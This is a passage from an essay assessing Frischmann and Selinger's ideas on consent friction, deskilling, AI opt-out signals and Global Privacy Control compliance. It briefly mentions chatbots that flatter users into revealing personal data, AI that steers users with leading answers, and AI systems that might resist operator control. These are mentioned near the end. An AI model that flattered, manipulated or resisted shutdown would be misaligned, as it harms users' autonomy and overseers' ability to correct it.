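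One objection is that hardly anyone reads an insurance policy or a mortgage either. Frischmann and Selinger reply that people who skip the fine print still think about the price and a few other important terms. Online services often appear to be free, but users hand over data in exchange without noticing. This is a good answer for free services but a weaker one for paid subscriptions, where users can see the monthly fee.

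Other people say they decided long ago to accept terms with a click and rely on courts, journalists and the market to catch any outrageous ones. Frischmann and Selinger doubt that they did, because these people can never remember when they made the decision. But few people remember deciding to trust bridges, and that trust is sensible as long as engineers inspect the bridges. Frischmann and Selinger also give a stronger reply, that courts, journalists and the market can catch only the most egregious terms.

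Courts have made some demands of designers. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a web page mentioned the licence terms for its software below the download button, where users would see them only if they scrolled. A federal appeals court held that people who downloaded the software could not reasonably have known about the terms. Designers responded by making such notices more conspicuous. That helps people see that a contract exists, but they can still accept it without thinking about it.

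### A contract that makes people stop

Frischmann and Selinger propose that courts refuse to enforce automatic contracts. A company would need evidence that the customer had deliberated about the most important terms, and could choose how to produce it. It might make customers type out a key sentence or answer a question about it.

The smart television might show a two-sentence notice that the maker will record speech and share it with advertisers. The buyer would then answer a question about who receives the recordings, and would see the notice again after a wrong answer. The maker would keep the answers in case of a dispute. Frischmann and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi take up this approach in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* (2025). In *Slowing Down the Clicks*, a review of their article, Kim (2026) notes that they look beyond legal doctrine and legislation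 to the design of assent.

Such a screen would serve freedom from engineered determinism by restoring an occasion for judgment, much as the exercise journal did for students. It would also serve the freedom to be off, because people can't sensibly refuse monitoring they don't know about. But a buyer who understands the terms may still have no way to refuse them except to return the television. The design would do much more good if answering "no" switched off the microphone and left the rest of the television working. Companies would also have an incentive to write very easy questions, and customers might learn to pass them as automatically as they now click "I agree", so somebody independent would have to check what customers had understood.

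### Speed bumps

A contract quiz is an example of prosocial friction-in-design, meaning deliberate delay, effort or interruption that benefits users or society. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, use the speed bump to explain the idea. A bump jolts a fast driver but hardly affects a slow one, so drivers who care only about their own comfort and cars slow down. This protects pedestrians they may not have considered. The road stays open, and nobody proposes bumps on every street. Research in many countries has found that speed bumps reduce speeds and pedestrian injuries.

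The best evidence for friction on screens comes from security research. Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong (2008) sent 60 participants simulated phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to steal information, and compared their responses to active and passive browser warnings. The active warnings interrupted participants and made them choose what to do, and 79 percent of those who saw one heeded it. Only one participant heeded a passive warning, which people could ignore while they carried on. An interruption can prevent a mistake, at least when people see it for the first time in a laboratory.

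Evidence from large platforms is harder to interpret. WhatsApp began restricting forwarding in India after false rumours of child kidnapping led to lynchings, and in 2020 it let users pass on a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time. The company reported a 70 percent fall in the spread of such messages, but this is its own figure, and a fall in forwarding doesn't show how many fewer people believed a rumour. In *Fact and Friction*, Ohm, Gordon-Tapiero and Ramaswami (2023) confirmed many of WhatsApp's claims about the mechanism but also found many ways around the limits.

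Twitter tried a gentler measure, asking people whether they wanted to open an article before sharing it. The company reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40 percent more often. Such friction can also backfire. Frischmann and Benesch suspect that TikTok's "sensitive content" warning, with its red button for skipping the video, makes some users more eager to watch.

These studies all measure what people did next, but none tests whether friction improves people's capacity to reflect, which freedom from engineered determinism requires. In his keynote, Frischmann conceded that there is no research on online friction comparable to the decades of research behind traffic calming. Platforms have the resources to run these experiments but are not required to publish the results.

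Friction also takes users' time and effort and can annoy them. Frischmann and Benesch say that critics should measure these harms and weigh them against the benefits, as traffic engineers do, and they agree that too much friction would probably bring the digital economy to a halt. Friction can also burden some people more than others. A speed bump delays ambulances and jolts cyclists who were never speeding, and a CAPTCHA can shut out people with poor sight.

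Cookie notices point to a bigger problem for the programme. They have added an extra step to many website visits, and Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that people may respond with fatigue and frustration. Many people click the notices away, which is the habit that contract reform is supposed to break. This suggests saving friction for a few decisions with serious or lasting consequences, such as putting a microphone in the living room, and not adding it to routine ones, such as visiting a recipe site.

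### Free speech

In the United States, companies would challenge many friction laws on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Frischmann and Benesch answer that governments have long regulated when, where and how people speak. A city can require a permit for a parade or ban megaphones at night. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume of public concerts by requiring performers to use the city's sound system and technician.

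The government must justify such a rule without reference to what people are saying, tailor it narrowly to a significant public interest, and leave ample other ways to communicate. Courts usually uphold laws they judge by this standard. Laws that single out particular content must survive a much harsher test, strict scrutiny, and courts usually strike them down. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a town's law that restricted signs giving directions to events, such as church services, more tightly than political signs.

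A law modelled on WhatsApp's limit would therefore have a reasonable chance in court, because it would slow every much-forwarded message, true or false. A law that slowed only election rumours would almost certainly fail. Even neutral measures might be struck down. The law professor Ellen Goodman doubted that courts would uphold the ones in a Senate bill that proposed research and then rules on screen-time alerts and prompts before sharing. Since then, the Supreme Court has treated a platform's curation of its main feed as protected expression, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which will make it harder to regulate how feeds work. Contract reform is probably less risky, since a court that declines to enforce an agreement isn't stopping anyone from speaking.

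### Friction that keeps customers in

Companies already use friction for their own purposes. Frischmann's example is the iPhone's main setting for location tracking. Users could turn tracking on by touching one button, but to turn it off they had to touch the button, read a warning and confirm by touching red text. Apple later added prompts that let people decide app by app, but the main switch kept its lopsided design. This design doesn't deceive or force anyone, which is why Frischmann and Benesch think consumer law tends to miss such cases. They want rules that limit this kind of friction and rules that require the prosocial kind.

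Subscriptions are also easy to start and hard to cancel. In *Cancellation of Subscriptions* (2026), New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed a rule to make cancelling easy. One woman wrote in support that she had spent nearly an hour trying to leave an online grocery service, whose chatbot accepted her cancellation only after she had asked five times.

Frischmann, Selinger, Vardi and the information scientist Sarah Rajtmajer filed a joint comment on April 15, 2026, and attached an excerpt from *Re-Engineering Humanity*. They welcomed making it easier to leave but asked the city to make signing up harder too. They wrote that a company that designs a consent screen should have to produce reliable evidence that customers understand the important terms. They also warned that the rule might backfire by leading people to believe, wrongly, that they were sufficiently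 protected and by making one-click agreement seem normal.

The warning is speculative, and someone stuck in a gym membership has good reason to want easier cancellation first. The two reforms are compatible in any case. The comment praises symmetry, meaning that joining and leaving should be equally easy or difficult, but its own argument supports asking for more thought before joining than before leaving. That would be better for customers, because joining creates a continuing obligation and may involve handing over personal data for years, while leaving usually just ends the payments.

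## What would the freedoms require of AI and automation?

Frischmann and Selinger expect the main danger of automation to come from people who use machines to optimize other people. In *Utopia?*, they find the gradual spread of smart environments built by human engineers more plausible than a story like *The Matrix*, in which artificial minds wake up and enslave humanity. On this view, an AI system that follows every instruction could still be dangerous, since an employer could instruct it to plan each minute of a worker's day.

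### Steering people on foot

Their main example of automation is an experiment on walking. In *Cruise Control for Pedestrians*, Pfeiffer, Dünte and colleagues (2015) stuck electrodes over the sartorius, a long muscle that crosses the front of the thigh, and sent a weak current through it as the leg swung forward. This turned the leg outwards, so the foot landed at an angle and the walker changed course. In the laboratory, the current turned blindfolded people by about 16 degrees per metre on average, but the effect varied greatly. Of the 18 recruits, one felt unwell and left, two did not respond, and three others barely turned. Four men then walked two routes through a park while an experimenter followed and pressed a button for each turn. They made no navigation errors, and all said they could stop or turn against the current whenever they liked.

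Max Pfeiffer hoped to free people from staring at maps on their phones, but *Utopia?* quotes him telling *Wired* that most of his volunteers wanted to check email as they walked. Frischmann and Selinger conclude that a designer's intentions alone do not determine how people use a technology. People under pressure to reply quickly will fill any spare attention with messages, and employers will claim the saved time, as in Riggio's example of the self-driving car.

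The experiment is weak support for such a broad conclusion. Only four people took the walks in the park, which lasted about 20 minutes in all, and the published interviews describe just one who tried reading while walking. People may also treat a new gadget differently from one they have worn for a year. Still, a device that frees people's attention plausibly gives them no particular reason to focus on something other than a screen.

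The walkers had the freedom to be off in the narrow sense, because they could override the current. Frischmann and Selinger accept that someone who picks the destination and lets the electrodes steer seems to keep their autonomy. They object to the reasoning behind the device, because if walking is only a burden to minimize, so are chewing and smiling. They contrast the electrodes with a blind person's cane, which an experienced user feels as an extension of their body and which lets them do more.

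The contrast is useful, but the same device can fall on either side of it, depending on who uses it and how. Pfeiffer suggested that his system could help older people get home when they are confused. For them it might work much as a cane does, but a healthy commuter who wore it every day might forget the way to the office.

### Does relying on AI weaken people?

Frischmann said in his 2026 keynote that outsourcing thinking on a large scale leads only to "idiocracy", and he listed deskilling among his worries about generative AI. He cited no studies, but some now exist.

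Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop is surprising because the doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop.

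Two randomized experiments tested learners instead. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school through several maths lessons. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent better in practice than pupils without one, but 17 percent worse in an exam that everyone took unaided. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers and held back the answers scored 127 percent better in practice, and did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot.

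In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Developers with an AI assistant were not significantly faster than those without one, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who only let it write the code.

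These results support a modest version of Frischmann's claim. People can lose or fail to gain the particular skill they hand over to a tool, at least for a while, and the tool's design makes a large difference. None of the studies measured general judgment, let alone free will, and none followed people for years.

Losing skills can take away people's freedom to be off, apart from any effect on how they form their intentions. A doctor who has come to depend on the AI can't easily work without it, even if the hospital lets her turn it off. This is a problem even if the lost skill hardly matters while the AI is available, just as few people miss doing long division.

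### Access to AI and freedom from it

Frischmann gave his keynote on February 1, 2026, to a community that has spent decades trying to connect everyone to the telephone and then to the internet. He argued that freedom from AI matters more than constant access to it. He still supports universal access to the infrastructure people need, but doubts that AI is part of it. He thinks open access to ChatGPT has not democratized education, law or therapy, and has created a lot of unpaid work for teachers, parents and health workers.

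He dismisses the case for access too quickly. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may get a useful explanation of an eviction notice from a chatbot, although a mistake could do serious harm. Frischmann and Selinger also give a good argument for access in *Utopia?*, where they write that canes, wheelchairs and artificial limbs can expand people's sense of agency, especially when society pays to make them widely available. They add that tapping with a cane cannot reveal how grey a street looks, "at least, not yet". Phone apps now use AI to describe such things aloud, and a blind person who relies on one has little reason to rank freedom from AI above access to it.

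This objection doesn't refute Frischmann's point about inequality. The rich can use AI or pay for a human tutor or doctor when they prefer one. Poorer people could lose that choice if schools and clinics replace staff with software to save money. A society could offer AI widely and still protect the freedom to be off, as long as people who decline it get a comparable service. This would be expensive where human staff cost more than software, and Frischmann doesn't say who should pay.

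### Slow governance

For institutions, he proposes "slow governance". An organization that wants a smart system should first show that the system suits the setting and is fit for a legitimate purpose. It should also compare the system with the means the organization already has. He developed the idea for cities but would extend it to schools, businesses, government agencies and even families. He advises people to put "supposedly" in front of "smart" and to ask who gains what intelligence, and for what purpose.

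*Re-Engineering Humanity* opens with a school district's use of activity watches. This requirement would have forced the district to explain what it could learn from nine days of tracking that it couldn't learn from a paper log, and who else would learn about the children. That would have been a better discussion than the one the district had, which was mostly about consent forms.

A new system often can't be shown to work until somebody has tried it. A rule that required proof before any use would protect existing methods, however bad they were, and could delay help for a pupil who is failing maths. Small trials with an end date and a comparison group would suit the proposal's aim better than a ban. Somebody other than the seller should judge the results. Frischmann asks who decides and how, but leaves the answer to each institution.

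### A signal against unwanted AI

Slow governance doesn't help people whose software suddenly gains a chatbot through an automatic update. Frischmann complains that companies are adding generative AI to office software, search and video calls this way, without considering whether customers want it. He suggests motives such as keeping up with rivals, collecting data and introducing the AI before anyone can object. These are guesses, but he is right that none of them reflects what users want. He also sees a privacy risk, because chatbots that flatter people may lure them into revealing more about themselves.

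As a remedy, Frischmann and the computer scientist Sebastian Zimmeck propose a setting that a person would choose once. The person's device would then send software companies a standard signal that they want no generative AI integration, and state law would require companies that received the signal to leave the AI out. Frischmann said in February that this was "in the works", and that people always told him it would never pass politically.

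A more detailed plan followed in October. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Frischmann and Zimmeck, sets out the choices people should have about AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Two of these choices directly concern the freedom to be off: companies may not integrate an agent without the user's genuine consent, and an agent may not run in the background unless the user has chosen that. Other choices would let people make an agent leave when its task is done, or require it to ask before it spends money.

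The October plan goes further than the keynote's February proposal, under which people who did nothing would get the AI. Under the October plan, the company would first need their agreement and evidence that they understood what they were agreeing to, as in Frischmann's contract reform.

Kochar and colleagues also examined the documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies. Of the 22 products to which the question applied, 18 let users turn an AI feature on or off. Only 8 of 24 let them stop background activity and unprompted suggestions. The researchers recorded what companies say their settings do and did not test them. Even so, off switches for visible features seem to be common already, while people seem to have much less control over AI that acts unasked.

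The researchers then built eight prototypes. In one, a user lets an assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool for sending email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. Normally both tools would start working immediately, as if the original consent covered them, but the prototype keeps them off until the user approves. In another, an agent researches a phone on eight publishers' websites and passes on the user's preference not to be tracked. Publishers that honour the preference stop recording the visits, but the AI provider still has a log of every query. If any system along the way fails to pass on the preference, no site further down the chain can honour it.

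The technical half looks feasible, at least in a demonstration. But the common protocols agents use to communicate have no field for such preferences, and the prototypes used an existing privacy signal instead. The legal half is further off, since the United States has no legal framework for AI agents and most states lack even a comprehensive privacy law.

### What happened to earlier signals

The existing signal is Global Privacy Control (GPC), which Zimmeck helped to design. When a person turns it on in a browser, every request the browser sends to a website carries the line "Sec-GPC: 1". Scripts on the page can also check for it. The signal is either on or not present, according to the explainer by W3C, the web's standards body. It expresses a wish that sites not sell or share personal data or use it to target advertising across different sites, according to *Can the GPC standard eliminate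 consent banners in the EU?* (2025). A shop that receives the signal can still record what the visitor looks at, so Frischmann overstated its reach when he described it in the keynote as a way to say "do not collect my personal information".

An earlier signal, Do Not Track, shows why Frischmann wants a law. The web-tracking survey *SoK* (2025) reports that every major browser adopted it after 2009, but no law required websites to obey it. California only required sites to disclose how they responded, so a site could legally ignore the signal if it said so. GPC, by contrast, has legal force in several states. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) lists five California enforcement cases since 2022, including ones against Sephora and Disney.

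Legal force has helped, but many sites still don't comply. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, visited 11,708 websites with an automated browser that sent the signal. Among the sites that appeared to sell or share data and stored a readable record of the visitor's choice, 44 percent recorded the opt-out properly in December 2023 and 45 percent did in April 2024.

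A later study, Aziz and Wilson's *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), found only a little more compliance. The researchers visited 7,896 leading sites from California in late 2025. About 47 percent of those that used the advertising industry's standard consent records marked the visitor as opted out. Most sites then loaded fewer tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to another company, but only 5 to 7 percent stopped loading them altogether. And 82.7 percent of advertisers never received a standard consent record. Some of this tracking may be legal, because California lets sites share data with contractors that don't use it for their own purposes, and outsiders can't see the contracts.

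Kochar and colleagues note that, from 2027, California will require every browser to include the signal. The *Preliminary Comment on CPPA Opt-Out Preference Signals*, a submission to the state's privacy agency, points out that this law, AB 566, will extend the signal beyond the privacy-conscious people who install it themselves. Users will still have to turn it on, however. Zimmeck, Kuller and colleagues explain in *Generalizable Active Privacy Choice* that many privacy laws prohibit opt-out settings that are on by default. AB 566 therefore helps people send the signal, but the compliance studies found the worst failures among its recipients.

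An AI signal would have some advantages over GPC, because people can see whether a chatbot button has appeared in their word processor and could report a company that ignored the signal. They can't tell, though, whether a company's servers run an AI over their documents. Researchers can check from outside whether companies honor GPC because tracking leaves traces in the browser, but a hidden AI system may leave none. Regulators would need the power to inspect companies' records.

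The signal would also have to be more than a single switch. In *The Global Privacy Control Is Limiting*, the privacy lawyer Andy Hepburn objects that GPC doesn't let people accept some targeted advertising while blocking the rest. Similarly, someone might want AI captions on video calls but no AI summaries of what they said. The October plan allows finer choices but acknowledges that too many could produce the same fatigue as cookie banners. A sensible compromise would be one switch that keeps all new AI features off, except those a person chooses to allow.

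### Other people's AI

A personal signal protects people from AI in their own software. It doesn't protect job applicants from an employer that ranks them with AI, since they aren't the users of that system. A pupil can't use a browser setting to refuse a tutoring program that the school bases its grades on. A colleague's AI agent that takes notes in a meeting or reads incoming email may process what everyone else said or wrote, regardless of the settings on their own devices. Laws or workplace rules would have to give these people a right to refuse, or at least a say before the system is introduced.

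Kochar and colleagues acknowledge that an AI can respect every setting and still undermine a user's autonomy with leading or suggestive answers. Such answers can shape what people want, so Kochar and colleagues' controls do more for the freedom to be off than for freedom from engineered determinism. Someone who has freely chosen to use a chatbot may need protection from manipulation more than another way to opt out.

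An operator's power to shut down an AI system is another kind of safeguard. It matters if the system malfunctions or resists control, but only the operator can use it. A hospital may be able to stop its AI triage program immediately, but a patient who arrives while the program is running still can't avoid it. If the hospital gave patients a right to refuse AI triage, it would also need enough nurses to assess them without making them wait much longer than everyone else.
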